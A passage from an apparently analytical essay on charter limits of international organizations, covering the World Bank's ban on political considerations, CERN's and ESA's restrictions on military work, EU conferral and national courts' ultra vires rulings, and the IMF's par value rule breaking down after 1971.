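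Bessent was still pressing both institutions in October 2026. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that he credited the Fund with "getting back to basics" but wanted it to go further. He also called on the Bank to drop its ban on financing gas exploration and production. The United States did make progress on Bank lending to China, and IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026) quotes him calling the planned end of that lending "an important milestone".

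Section 10 does little to help a member that wants the Bank to do less. Climate change and the exclusion of women from work both have large economic effects, so they pass every version of the economic test since 2006 and quite possibly Shihata's too. The American case is about priorities, and Bessent also wanted the Fund to do more to examine how "non-market policies" and exchange rates contribute to global imbalances, such as large trade surpluses and deficits. Ending loans to China has an ordinary economic justification, since China is now far richer than most borrowers and can raise money cheaply elsewhere. It also suits the United States, China's geopolitical rival, and section 10 offers no practical way to separate the two motives.

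### What remains of the ban

Critics can fairly say that the Bank's lawyers have left the clause with almost no effect. Most important political decisions have economic effects, so a ban that does not apply whenever such effects exist prohibits very little. The officials who apply the test work for the institution it is supposed to restrain. Governments also openly bring politics into the Board's decisions. A US law from 1977 instructs the American Director to oppose loans to governments that grossly violate human rights, unless the aid meets basic needs.

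The other view is that the clause still forces staff to give economic reasons and rules some things out. It helped the Bank resist the General Assembly in the 1960s. Lucey's *Development finance for security sector reform* describes how it also kept development banks out of police reform for decades. In 1990 an internal evaluation suggested that staff keep discreet contact with all the competing parties in a borrowing country, and Shihata warned that such contacts could easily look like interference. The Bank's work programme on governance that December excluded "overt political choices", such as favouring multiparty democracy. The Bank still does not make elections a general condition of its loans.

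The ban on interference has therefore lasted better than the rule that only economic considerations may guide decisions. Staff can usually recognize support for a political party, but "economic" has no obvious boundary once economists study courts, prisons and civil rights. This is consistent with Arsanjani's finding that organizations are more cautious with provisions that specifically limit their powers.

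Having to give economic reasons constrains staff when they must show how a law would harm a project, but it can also encourage them to keep quiet about their actual reasons. In 2006, a year after Uzbek government forces massacred hundreds of unarmed protesters in Andijan, the Bank stopped new lending to Uzbekistan but refused to link the decision publicly to repression. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, wrote in *Development Outreach* that the Bank was right to stop lending but had wasted a chance to connect governance with development. Silence was probably safer for the Bank's lawyers under section 10, but it left Uzbekistan and the other members with no public reason to test against the clause.

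## CERN and the European Space Agency: charter bans on military work

The charters of CERN and the European Space Agency (ESA) restrict military work, much as the World Bank's restricts politics. CERN's members have kept to their ban for more than seventy years. ESA's members mostly avoided defence for decades, but in November 2025 they approved a programme that includes surveillance satellites for defence users, without amending the charter. Most ESA members also belong to CERN, and neither organization can amend its purposes clause unless every member accepts. The two differ in the wording of the restriction and in how useful their work is to armed forces.

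### Why CERN's ban was easy to keep

Twelve states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* in 1953. Article II confines CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and related work. It also says that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2025), printed both rules unchanged in the year Slovenia became a full member.

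In 1953 any joint laboratory with "nuclear" in its name needed to reassure people that it would not work on bombs. The physicists who planned CERN had already dropped the idea of a shared reactor, which would have had military and commercial value, and chosen particle accelerators instead. The original treaty (FCDO, 1960) gives the laboratory's subject as "high energy particles". Physicists collide these particles to learn what matter is made of, and nobody has found a practical way to turn the results into a weapon. In the 1980s some physicists worried that antimatter might one day trigger hydrogen bombs, but CERN estimates that all the antimatter it has ever made would power a light bulb for a few minutes.

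The duty to publish makes CERN even less attractive to armies, which usually want to keep research from their enemies. It also makes the ban easier to police, because a secret project would break the Convention whatever its purpose. Armies can still use what CERN publishes, and they all use the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there in 1989. That does not breach Article II, which restricts only CERN's own work.

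CERN members that wanted nuclear weapons had their own laboratories. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland studied nuclear weapons at home. None of them had any reason to do this work at CERN, where other members could see it. The members therefore gave up almost nothing by accepting the ban on military work, so CERN is weak evidence that a similar clause would hold if members badly wanted to break it.

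CERN's members amended the Convention when they wanted something it didn't allow. The original text provided for one laboratory, but by the late 1960s they were planning an accelerator too big for its site. According to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the CERN Council chose to amend the treaty to permit a second laboratory instead of founding a new organization. The amendment did not change the clause on military work.

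### The break with Russia

CERN worked with Soviet physicists through much of the Cold War, but its Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, the month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Many physicists refused to sign papers alongside Russian institutes, so for about a year the teams at CERN's largest accelerator posted their results online but held them back from journals. Posting the results online still satisfied the Convention, which only requires that they be generally available. CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia expired on 30 November 2024, and roughly 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their access.

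The military clause had little to do with this decision, because it restricts CERN's own work, not its choice of partners. The clause was more relevant to CERN's separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, an international organization that Russia hosts and largely funds. CERN kept the agreement despite objections from Ukraine, which alleged that the institute had links to Russia's arms industry. Even if the allegation is true, particle physics done with the institute is not work for military requirements. The objection was serious, but it concerned sanctions and politics more than Article II.

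### Two meanings of "peaceful"

ESA's charter, the 1975 Convention, is vaguer. According to ESA, its purpose is to promote European cooperation in space research, technology and applications "for exclusively peaceful purposes". The Convention doesn't define "peaceful", and the history of European rocketry does little to clarify the term. The 1962 charter of ESA's launcher predecessor, FCDO's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation* (1964), also contained the phrase "common action for peaceful purposes", but the first stage of that organization's rocket was Blue Streak, which Britain had designed as a nuclear missile.

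Space lawyers disagree about whether "peaceful" means non-military or only non-aggressive. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 uses the term without defining it. The International Institute of Space Law's *Peaceful Purposes* describes a continuing dispute over whether the term adds anything to the general law on the use of force. The United States has long favoured the non-aggressive reading. State practice also supported that reading, since both superpowers had spy satellites by the early 1960s.

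Persoz (2023) argues that the looser reading leaves the principle without content, because "peaceful" then means no more than the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The same objection applies to ESA, since all its members already have a duty not to commit aggression and a clause that bars ESA only from aggressive work adds very little. Drafters of the period knew how to write a wider ban. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and then prohibits "any measures of a military nature", with an exception for military staff and equipment used in science.

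In its early years ESA acted as if the stricter reading were correct, and members such as Britain and France ran their military satellites nationally. This was already changing by 2002, when Jean-Pol Poncelet, a former Belgian defence minister working at ESA, said the phrase no longer meant what ESA's founders had intended. Finabel (2024), a research centre for European land forces, quotes him as saying it "basically comes down to 'non-aggressive'".

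The technology made this change easier because it has both civilian and military uses. ESA developed the EU's Galileo navigation satellites, which guide delivery vans and tanks equally well and also carry an encrypted signal. In Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *A Conversation with Josef Aschbacher, Director General of the European Space Agency* (2025), Aschbacher said that member states had asked for this signal specifically for defence and government users. He said about a hundred ESA projects had some connection to security, including IRIDE, an Italian system of 68 Earth observation satellites for civilian and defence use.

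ESA was slower to publicise this work. As late as May 2024, an interviewer for SpaceWatch.Global (2024) told an ESA representative that the agency "still avoids any connections to defence".

### The Bremen decisions

In 2024 ESA's members discussed at length how far the agency could go. Space4Peace's *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan* quotes Aschbacher as saying that the Convention did not need changing because the members now interpreted "peaceful purposes" to include defence. In June 2025 the ESA Council cleared the way for European Resilience from Space (ERS), a new optional programme for "resilience and security purposes" (ESA, 2025). Its main project is a network of optical and radar satellites that could image the same place about every thirty minutes.

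Ministers from ESA's 23 member states met in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025 and set out the new mandate in their Resolution on Elevating the Future of Europe through Space. According to a shortened quotation in ESA's slides, the resolution recognizes that ESA's framework provides "the credentials and tools" to develop space technologies and systems "for security and defence and to implement corresponding activities". In its press release, ESA (2025) called the mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a historic change, but the word "aggressive" does not appear in the passage quoted in the slides. The chair of the Council, Renato Krpoun, also told reporters that ESA could do "nothing aggressive", and that it would develop the systems but leave the European Commission or national governments to operate them, according to The Space Review's *A big win for European space*.

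Members pledged a record €22.3 billion to ESA as a whole for three years. The sum for ERS is less certain, but it was probably about €1.2 billion. Payload's *Q&A With Laurent Jaffart, ESA's Director of Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity* puts it slightly higher, and UNITED24 Media's *Europe enters new era of space militarization* gives $1.39 billion, which is nearly the same. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025) reported that members had approved €1.35 billion, but The Space Review gives that as the amount ESA requested and notes that the agency published no separate total for ERS pledges. ESA kept the programme open for further pledges into 2026 because, as Payload reported, Aschbacher hoped to attract money from defence budgets.

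Some members were keen to pay. Parsonson's *Europe in Space* reports that they pledged €166.63 million for the Earth observation element against a target of €100 million, while human and robotic exploration fell more than 20 per cent short of the €3.7 billion ESA wanted. Defence24's *ESA launches into European defence* reports that Poland, which had lobbied for the new role, raised its overall contribution from €194 million to €731 million. Poland may also host an ESA centre for security work.

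ESA moved quickly in 2026. On 1 February it opened a directorate whose work is to follow the "security and defence priorities" of ESA's members, the EU and European defence agencies (ESA, *Laurent Jaffart appointed Director of Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity*, 2026). In March the Council approved Canada's participation in the Earth observation element. By the summer, officials had agreed on what the satellites must be able to do (Aviation Week, *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash*). In September ESA (2026) announced design studies by Leonardo, an Italian arms and aerospace company, and ICEYE, a Finnish company whose radar images Ukraine's armed forces use. The European Commission is paying for the studies and plans to start the full service in 2028.

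### A rereading without an amendment

ESA's members changed what they were willing to do under Article II without amending it. The agency now denies that its interpretation has changed. It told Parsonson that it and its members had "consistently" read the clause to prohibit only "aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace". Some evidence supports this. UNOOSA (2018), a paper on ESA for the UN's space committee, had already tied the clause's wording to the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty, and a space lawyer whom Parsonson interviewed dated the broader reading back at least twenty years. But ESA's claim is hard to reconcile with Poncelet's remark that the founders had meant something else. The historic change of 2025 was probably in policy and funding, and the legal change had come earlier, without any formal decision that a parliament could have debated.

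ESA still has a good legal case. The members wrote the Convention, and their subsequent practice now supports the looser reading. ERS is optional, so a government that dislikes it does not have to pay for it, unlike the UN members who objected to peacekeeping in 1962. This made agreement easier but gave reluctant members less reason to defend the limit. An amendment would have needed acceptance by all 23 states, including neutral Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, and might have started a public argument in each of them.

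### Banning uses of a dual-use technology

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. Aschbacher is right that space has always been dual-use, but that doesn't mean no ban could work. The table applies CERN's wording and ESA's current reading to five projects.

| Project | CERN: no "work for military requirements" | ESA: "peaceful", read as non-aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| A weather satellite whose forecasts an air force also uses | Allowed | Allowed |
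| An encrypted navigation signal that defence ministries request | Banned | Allowed |
| Surveillance satellites built to defence ministries' specifications | Banned | Allowed |
| A missile for shooting down attacking bombers | Banned | Probably allowed |
| A missile for a planned invasion | Banned | Banned |

CERN's test is easier to apply because it depends on why an organization does the work, which officials can usually find in a contract or a list of requirements. Whether a product serves aggression depends on what a state later does with it. A satellite image of a tank column can help an army defend a town or attack one, and the satellite's designers cannot know which. ESA's decision not to operate the satellites keeps its staff out of military operations, but it also means ESA will have handed over the satellites before anyone uses them.

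Even with CERN's wording, a government could have its environment ministry order satellites with exactly the resolution its army wanted. A charter could instead limit the product's capabilities, for example by forbidding images sharp enough to identify a vehicle, but rescue teams need sharp images too. The broader the civilian uses of a technology, the more civilian work such a limit would prevent, and the easier it is to find a civilian reason for building the military version.

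Wording only partly explains why the two bans fared so differently. ESA stayed largely out of defence for many years under the same vague word, "peaceful", partly because its members, like CERN's, met their military needs at home. By 2025 national systems no longer met those needs. Aschbacher estimated that all the national imaging satellites together might supply five to twenty pictures a day, far fewer than some users wanted, and he argued that only ESA had the technical ability to build the larger system. The war in Ukraine and doubts about American support made the need more urgent. ESA's members would have faced the same pressure under a clause like CERN's, but they would have had to amend the Convention openly or build the satellites through another body.

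## The European Union: limited powers, wide reading and national courts that object

Unlike CERN and ESA, the European Union has a court that can annul its acts for breaching its founding treaties. Member states, EU institutions and sometimes private parties can bring cases to this court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and its rulings bind national courts. The Court has seldom annulled a law for exceeding the EU's powers, even though judges should be able to hold an international organization to its limits here if they can anywhere. Several national courts have claimed the right to decide for themselves whether the EU has exceeded its powers.

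### What the members conferred

The EU calls its version of the speciality principle conferral. It requires each EU law to have a legal basis, which is a treaty article that authorizes the law. That article also determines the voting rule, so the choice of article can decide whether a single government has a veto.

Subsidiarity limits how the EU uses its powers. In a field that it shares with its members, the EU should act only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough on their own and it could do better. Rules on pollution in a river that crosses four countries would easily pass this test, but rules on noise from village bars would not. Since 2009 national parliaments have had eight weeks to object to a draft law on this ground. If enough of them object, usually a third, the Commission must reconsider the draft. They have reached the threshold only three times, and the Commission withdrew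 one of those proposals. The Court has apparently never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity.

Two articles give the EU unusually wide powers. One is the flexibility clause, now Article 352, which lets the EU act without a specific power when action is necessary to achieve one of the treaties' objectives. This is close to a written version of the implied powers doctrine, but every government and the European Parliament must agree. In the 1970s and early 1980s, members used an earlier version of the clause to start environmental and regional policies that the founding treaty did not mention.

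The other is the internal market power, now Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonize national laws so that goods, services, people and capital can move freely between members. It requires only a qualified majority, currently 55 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the population, and the law also binds governments that voted against it. Critics call the EU's gradual expansion into fields its members meant to keep "competence creep", and they usually cite Article 114 as an example.

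### Tobacco advertising: a health aim with a market basis

In 1998 the EU banned almost all tobacco advertising. The argument for its power to do so went roughly like this:

1. Governments want fewer people to smoke, but the treaty's article on public health rules out harmonizing national health laws.
2. Some members ban tobacco advertising and others allow it.
3. A country with a ban might one day stop foreign magazines that carry cigarette advertisements, which would obstruct trade.
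4. A single rule for every member would remove that risk, so the EU can use its market power.
5. The single rule it chooses is a ban.

Each step is plausible, but the same argument would work for almost any subject, because national laws differ on nearly everything and most differences hinder some trade.

Germany, which had opposed the directive, asked the Court to annul it. It argued that less than 5 per cent of magazines crossed borders and that member states hardly traded posters. The directive still allowed advertising only at the point of sale, which made up 2 per cent of the industry's advertising budget. Germany therefore argued that the directive almost abolished the market it was supposed to improve.

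In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court of Justice of the EU annulled an entire directive, holding that the treaty's market article gives no general power to regulate the market. A law based on that article must genuinely help trade between members or remove appreciable distortions of competition. The court reasoned that if the smallest distortion were enough, the legislature's powers would be "practically unlimited".

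They then went through the ban item by item. The EU could ban tobacco advertisements in magazines and newspapers, because national laws were getting stricter and were likely to create barriers to the foreign press. It could also ban some sponsorship, since differing rules led organizers to move sports events between countries. But banning cinema advertisements, or logos on café parasols and ashtrays, did nothing to help trade in those products. The directive also let member states impose stricter rules, so complying with it did not guarantee a product access to other countries' markets. The judges refused to keep only the lawful parts of the ban, because that would have meant rewriting the directive themselves.

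The limit held, but it constrained the legislature little. According to Quimbee's *Germany v. European Parliament and Council (Tobacco advertising II)*, a replacement directive banned tobacco advertising in printed publications and on radio, and stopped tobacco companies from sponsoring radio programmes. Germany sued again and lost in 2006. The judges had already said in 2000 that health could be a decisive factor in a market law, as long as the law met the conditions for using the market power. Their test therefore concerns what a law does for trade, and a law can meet it even if legislators had another motive.

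*Case C-380/03, Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament and Council* (2007) notes that the 2000 judgment was the first to annul a directive for exceeding this power. It appears to be the only one so far. The Court has since upheld price caps on mobile phone calls abroad and a ban in nearly all of the EU on selling snus, a tobacco that users place under the lip. So few annulments could mean the Court is lenient or the EU's lawyers have become careful. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill suggested that this care may lie mainly in the wording when he called the case law a "drafting guide", which shows legislators what to write if they want a law to survive.

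### The minimum wage judgment of 2025

The treaties let the EU support its members' policies on working conditions, but expressly exclude pay and the right of association, which covers joining a trade union. In October 2022 the EU nevertheless adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages. EZA's *Minimum wage directive case* explains that the directive also requires members to promote collective bargaining if collective agreements cover less than 80 per cent of their workers. Denmark, which has no statutory minimum wage and leaves pay to unions and employers, asked the Court to annul the directive, and Sweden supported the request. In January 2025 the Court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, recommended annulling the whole directive.

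On 11 November 2025 the judges annulled two provisions and upheld the rest. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025) explains that the exclusion covers only "direct interference" in setting pay or in the right of association. If it covered every law that has some link to pay or affects wages in practice, the EU's power over working conditions would mean very little.

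Both annulled provisions applied to countries with a statutory minimum wage. The first listed criteria they had to consider when setting it, including its purchasing power, the general level of wages and long-term productivity. The judges held that this list harmonized part of the minimum wage itself. The second barred countries that automatically index the minimum from letting it fall. The rules on collective bargaining survived, partly because they do not oblige governments to make more workers join unions. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes the judgment of the EU Court* (2025) presents the outcome as largely a victory.

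That is a fair description, since the EU can still push members towards higher wages indirectly. The judges read the exclusion in the organization's favour, as the World Bank did with its ban on politics. Still, because the list of exclusions included the word "pay", the judges had a definite reason to remove two rules that a large majority of governments had approved. A general promise to respect national traditions would probably not have been enough.

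### Germany's test for EU acts

The Court of Justice maintains that it alone can declare an EU act invalid. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never fully accepted this. In its view, EU law applies in Germany because the German parliament approved the treaties, and parliament never approved acts that go beyond them.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first set out this position in October 1993, when it allowed Germany to ratify the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. According to Anagnostaras's *Activation of the Ultra Vires Review*, the judges claimed the power to review whether EU institutions had exceeded their powers, and to declare an act inapplicable in Germany if they had. A German government paper from that November, in the collection German History in Documents and Images, noted that the court had not examined the procedure for doing this.

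In *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the German Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany may not give the EU the power to extend its own powers, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The court said it would check whether EU acts exceed the EU's powers or damage the core of the German constitution, which no amendment can change. It let Germany ratify the treaty only after parliament had strengthened its own role in EU decisions. For example, Germany's representative may not agree to use the flexibility clause unless both chambers have approved. Because the clause requires unanimity, the German parliament can veto its use before the EU acts, which is usually much more effective than a lawsuit afterwards.

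In *Honeywell* (2010), the judges made the review much harder to use. A car parts company had hired a worker on a fixed-term contract under a German law that made such contracts easier for people aged 52 and over. In *Mangold* (2005), the Court of Justice had found this law incompatible with a general principle against age discrimination, which critics said the Court had invented. The company argued that *Mangold* was ultra vires, so German courts should have ignored it.

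The German Federal Constitutional Court's *The Mangold judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2010) sets three conditions for declaring an EU act ultra vires. The Court of Justice must first have had a chance to rule on the question, the breach must be manifest, and it must shift power from the members to the EU in a structurally significant way. The challenge to *Mangold* failed on the third condition, since an EU directive already covered age discrimination at work. Judge Landau dissented. He thought a manifest breach should be enough, because any power the EU takes without authority lacks democratic approval, however small the shift. His argument is logical, but his standard would have led to far more conflicts. *Constitutional Ultra Vires Review of European Acts Only Under Exceptional Circumstances* (2011) notes that observers had wondered after the Lisbon ruling whether the German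 court would again threaten to act against the EU without doing so.

### Czech pensions and a Danish severance payment

Czech judges were the first to act on the German idea. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the two new states divided responsibility for pensions according to where a worker's employer had its seat. Some Czechs therefore received lower Slovak pensions, and the Czech Constitutional Court ordered top-ups for them. In *Landtová* (2011), the Court of Justice held that paying the top-ups only to Czech citizens living in the Czech Republic was discrimination. Parliament responded by banning the top-ups, as the Constitutional Court's *Constitutional Court insists on its previous case-law concerning the so-called Slovak pensions* describes.

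In early 2012 the Constitutional Court declared *Landtová* ultra vires. Radio Prague's *Constitutional Court defies EU with ruling on Czech-Slovak pensions* summarizes the court's view that the pensioners had never worked in a foreign country and so were entitled to pensions at the Czech level. This view has some merit, because EU rules on migrant workers fit the break-up of a state badly. But the judges had not asked the Court of Justice about the point themselves, and a dispute over a small group of pensioners was clearly not a structural shift in power. Komarek (2012), in *Playing With Matches*, found the decision hard to explain in legal terms and attributed it largely to the psychology of the court and its judges, though he also held the government and another Czech court partly responsible.

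The Danish Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2016 on different grounds. The company Ajos had refused a severance payment to an employee, Karsten Rasmussen, because he was entitled to a pension, and Danish law allowed this. The Court of Justice told the Danish judges to set the law aside under the principle from *Mangold*. They refused by eight votes to one. They held that Denmark's act of accession to the EU did not authorize an unwritten principle that the Court of Justice developed later to override a Danish statute in a dispute between private parties. Rasmussen's estate lost the money, but the wider effect was small because Denmark had already changed the statute.

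### The European Central Bank's bonds

The most serious conflict began with bond purchases, an ordinary tool of central banking. In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) started a programme to buy government bonds and similar debt on the financial markets, to raise inflation towards its target of just under 2 per cent. The euro area's national central banks, including Germany's Bundesbank, made most of the purchases. By November 2019 purchases under the programme had reached about €2.1 trillion.

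The treaties give the ECB monetary policy but leave economic policy mainly to the members. Buying bonds on this scale affects both, because it lowers interest rates, which raises inflation and makes it cheaper for governments to borrow. Several groups of Germans complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which in 2017 put the question to the Court of Justice, as *Honeywell* required. In December 2018 the Court of Justice replied that the programme was lawful, having asked only whether the ECB had made a "manifest" error.

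On 5 May 2020 the German judges rejected that answer by seven votes to one, according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020). The German Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) gives their reasons. EU measures must be proportionate, so the ECB had to weigh its inflation target against the programme's effects on groups such as savers, tenants, banks and failing companies, and it had not shown that it did. The judges said that the Court of Justice had ignored these effects, and that its lenient standard would let the ECB gradually extend its own powers. They called the Court of Justice's reasoning "not comprehensible" and concluded that its judgment was also ultra vires and did not bind them.

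They did not decide whether the programme itself was disproportionate, saying they could not tell without the ECB's reasons. They rejected the complaint that the ECB was illegally financing governments, accepting the Court of Justice's conclusion despite considerable doubts about its reasoning.

The German judges had no authority over the ECB, so they gave orders to German institutions instead. The government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had to press the ECB for a proper assessment. Unless the ECB adopted a new decision explaining why the programme was proportionate, the Bundesbank had to leave it within three months and plan the sale of the bonds it already held. The Bundesbank is the largest national central bank, so its withdrawal could have caused serious trouble for the euro in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

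The EU institutions conceded nothing in public. On the day of the judgment, the European Central Bank's *ECB takes note of German Federal Constitutional Court ruling* (2020) repeated the bank's commitment to its inflation aim. European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records that, within a week, the Court of Justice restated that only it could find an EU institution in breach of EU law, and the President of the Commission said that the Court always had the final word.

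The dispute was settled without the ECB replying directly to the German court. At its regular meeting on 3 and 4 June, the ECB's Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of the purchases and concluded that they had helped growth and inflation considerably. On 26 June the Bundesbank passed ECB documents, some of them classified, to the German finance ministry, and members of the Bundestag could read them in an office for secret records. On 2 July, about a month before the deadline, a broad majority of the Bundestag resolved that the ECB had met the court's requirements, and the Bundesbank never had to stop buying.

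Two groups of complainants asked for an enforcement order, but the judges dismissed their requests in April 2021. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021) says that the government and the Bundestag had wide discretion over how to comply, and that the court did not have to decide in these proceedings whether the ECB's assessment met the treaty's requirements in every respect. Politicians therefore judged whether the ECB had complied.

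The Commission still opened a case against Germany in June 2021. It had warned that the judgment set "a dangerous precedent" (quoted in Brussels Report's *Primacy of EU law is being undermined*, 2021). It closed the case that December after obtaining the commitments listed in the European Commission's *December infringements package* (2021). Germany recognized the primacy of EU law and accepted that only the Court of Justice can review the legality of EU acts. The government also promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid another ultra vires finding.

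Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well?*, called this a complete disavowal of the judgment, which he thought right, but noted that the government has limited means of restraining the court because it cannot properly promise how independent judges will rule. He also thought it would have been wiser, and closer to the spirit of *Honeywell*, for the judges to go back to the Court of Justice for better reasons before declaring its ruling ultra vires. The judgment had a modest effect, since the ECB had to put its reasoning on record but did not have to buy fewer bonds.

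### Poland's rulings and the reply from Luxembourg

From 2015 Poland's Law and Justice government changed how the country appointed and disciplined judges. The Court of Justice held that the treaties require independent national courts, and in April 2020 it ordered Poland to suspend a new disciplinary chamber for judges. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal rejected such interim orders in July 2021. That October, at the request of the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, it held that parts of the treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, were incompatible with the Polish constitution.

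On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled against Poland on every point. National courts "cannot unilaterally determine the scope and limits" of the EU's powers, according to the Court's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025). A national court with doubts may only refer a question to the Court of Justice, even when it doubts that Court's own rulings. The Court also found that the Polish Tribunal was not an independent and lawful court. In December 2015 parliament had elected three of the Tribunal's judges to seats it had already filled in October, and the appointment of the Tribunal's president a year later had also broken the rules.

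Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025) reports that a former Law and Justice prime minister called the ruling a "usurpation". An opinion piece, Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025), argued that the Court of Justice had given itself the power to set the limits of its own authority. These critics had a political interest in saying so, but the objection is sound as far as it goes, and the German judges had made much the same point in 2020. The ruling is formally about Poland, but *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026) describes its conclusion as covering national constitutional courts in general, which includes Germany's.

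### Deterrent or excuse?

In its 2020 judgment, the German court said that EU law would no longer apply uniformly if every member's courts could readily decide whether EU acts were valid. But it also said that if national courts never did so, the EU's institutions would have sole authority over the treaties, even when their interpretation amounted to an amendment.

Those who favour national review argue that it deters overreach even if courts rarely use it. The German Constitutional Court claimed the power in 1993 and first used it 27 years later. The best evidence for deterrence comes from the related field of fundamental rights. In 1974 the same court said it would test Community acts against German fundamental rights for as long as the Community lacked adequate protection of its own. The Court of Justice then further developed the case law on rights that it had begun a few years earlier,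 and in 1986 the German court suspended this review. The evidence on limits to the EU's powers is weaker. *Tobacco Advertising* came seven years after the Maastricht ruling, but nobody can show that one led to the other. National courts do have leverage, because the EU relies on national authorities to carry out most of its decisions, just as the UN relied on the EU to freeze Kadi's assets.

Opponents answer that the same power lets any member opt out of rules it dislikes, and Poland is their strongest example. In 2020 Morawiecki publicly praised the German judgment as one of the most important in the EU's history. A year later his government relied on a tribunal with unlawfully appointed judges to escape common rules on judicial independence. The smaller cases did harm too, since Rasmussen's estate lost a payment that the estate of a similar employee in another member state might have received.

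The German judges were independent, consulted the EU Court of Justice first and demanded only an explanation, while the Polish tribunal tried to relieve its government of an obligation. If all national courts behaved like the German one, outside review would probably do more good than harm. But the German court imposed the *Honeywell* safeguards on itself, and a treaty that allows review by national courts cannot easily exclude courts that a government has captured.

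The lawyers Daniel Sarmiento and Joseph Weiler proposed a way around this in 2020. Disputes about the limits of EU powers would go on appeal to a special chamber of the Court of Justice, with equal numbers of EU judges and judges from national constitutional or supreme courts. Neither a single captured court nor the EU's judges alone could decide a case there. The members have not adopted the proposal.

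## The International Monetary Fund after 1971: a broken rule and a new purpose

The central rule of the International Monetary Fund's original charter was precise. Each member had to keep its currency within 1 per cent of a declared value. Between 1971 and 1973 the main members stopped doing so. They faced no penalty, and in 1978 they changed the charter to allow what they were already doing. By then the Fund was already moving into other work.

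### Fixed rates and the loans behind them

The founders wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1930s, when governments devalued their currencies and restricted imports to gain an advantage over one another. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), available in "The World and Japan" Database, required each member to declare a par value for its currency in gold or US dollars and keep market rates within 1 per cent of it. In January 1969, for example, West Germany's par value was 4 marks to the dollar, so its central bank had to buy or sell dollars when necessary to keep the rate between 3.96 and 4.04.

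A member could propose a change to its currency's par value to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the Articles did not define, but it had to consult the Fund first. The Fund could object only if the total change since the currency's first par value exceeded 10 per cent.

The Fund's loans helped members defend these rates. Each member paid gold and its own currency into a common pool according to its quota, a sum that broadly reflected the size of its economy. A country that was running out of dollars could normally draw up to a quarter of its quota each year and repay later. With a quota of $400 million, it could draw $100 million a year while it brought its imports and exports closer to balance.

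The system depended on an American promise to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. Obstfeld explains in *From the Postwar World Economy to the Modern World Economy, 1973–2023* that foreign governments' claims grew to exceed the US gold stock. If these governments had all asked for gold at once, the United States could not have paid them.

### August 1971 and March 1973

By 1971 investors were moving money between currencies faster than central banks could absorb it. On 5 May West Germany's central bank bought $1 billion in the first hour of trading to hold the mark down. It then stopped buying and let the mark float, so the market set its price. Canada had floated its dollar a year earlier (Truman 2017, *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System*).

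On 15 August 1971 President Nixon announced that the United States would "suspend temporarily" the exchange of dollars for gold. He also put a 10 per cent surcharge on dutiable imports. Two days later Bryant (1971), a Federal Reserve economist, assumed in *Checklist of Issues to be Resolved in Coming Weeks* that the surcharge was "essentially a bargaining chip". The United States wanted other countries to raise the value of their currencies.

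The United States had fairly clearly broken the Fund's Articles. Under them, a member that freely bought and sold gold automatically met its duty to keep exchange rates within the permitted range, and the United States had complied this way. Once it stopped selling gold, it had to hold the dollar within the range by other means, and it did not try. Joseph Gold, the Fund's General Counsel in 1971, later considered a defence of the American action in *Strengthening the Soft International Law of Exchange Arrangements* (1983) and concluded that its points "do not rebut the conclusion of illegality". He also noted that nobody from the State Department had attended the Camp David meeting where Nixon's advisers settled the plan.

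That December ten leading industrial countries agreed on new exchange rates, and the Fund introduced a temporary regime of "central rates" with wider margins (IMF 2004). The new rates lasted fifteen months. In February 1973 the United States devalued the dollar by a further 10 per cent, but speculators kept selling it, and European governments closed their exchange markets from 1 to 19 March. When the markets reopened, all the main currencies were floating, though officials still expected to return to fixed rates.

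### Five years of floating without a penalty

The Fund had no power to permit floating. Gold (1976) wrote in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* that a member that floats its currency "is in default, and the Fund cannot validate the practice". By then, he added, no member was maintaining an effective par value.

The Articles did contain an emergency clause. The Executive Directors could suspend the rules on exchange margins for 120 days by unanimous vote, and the Board of Governors could add 240 days with four-fifths of the votes. Any longer suspension required an amendment. If the Fund had invoked this clause in March 1973, the suspension would have run out in March 1974, four years before an amendment came into force.

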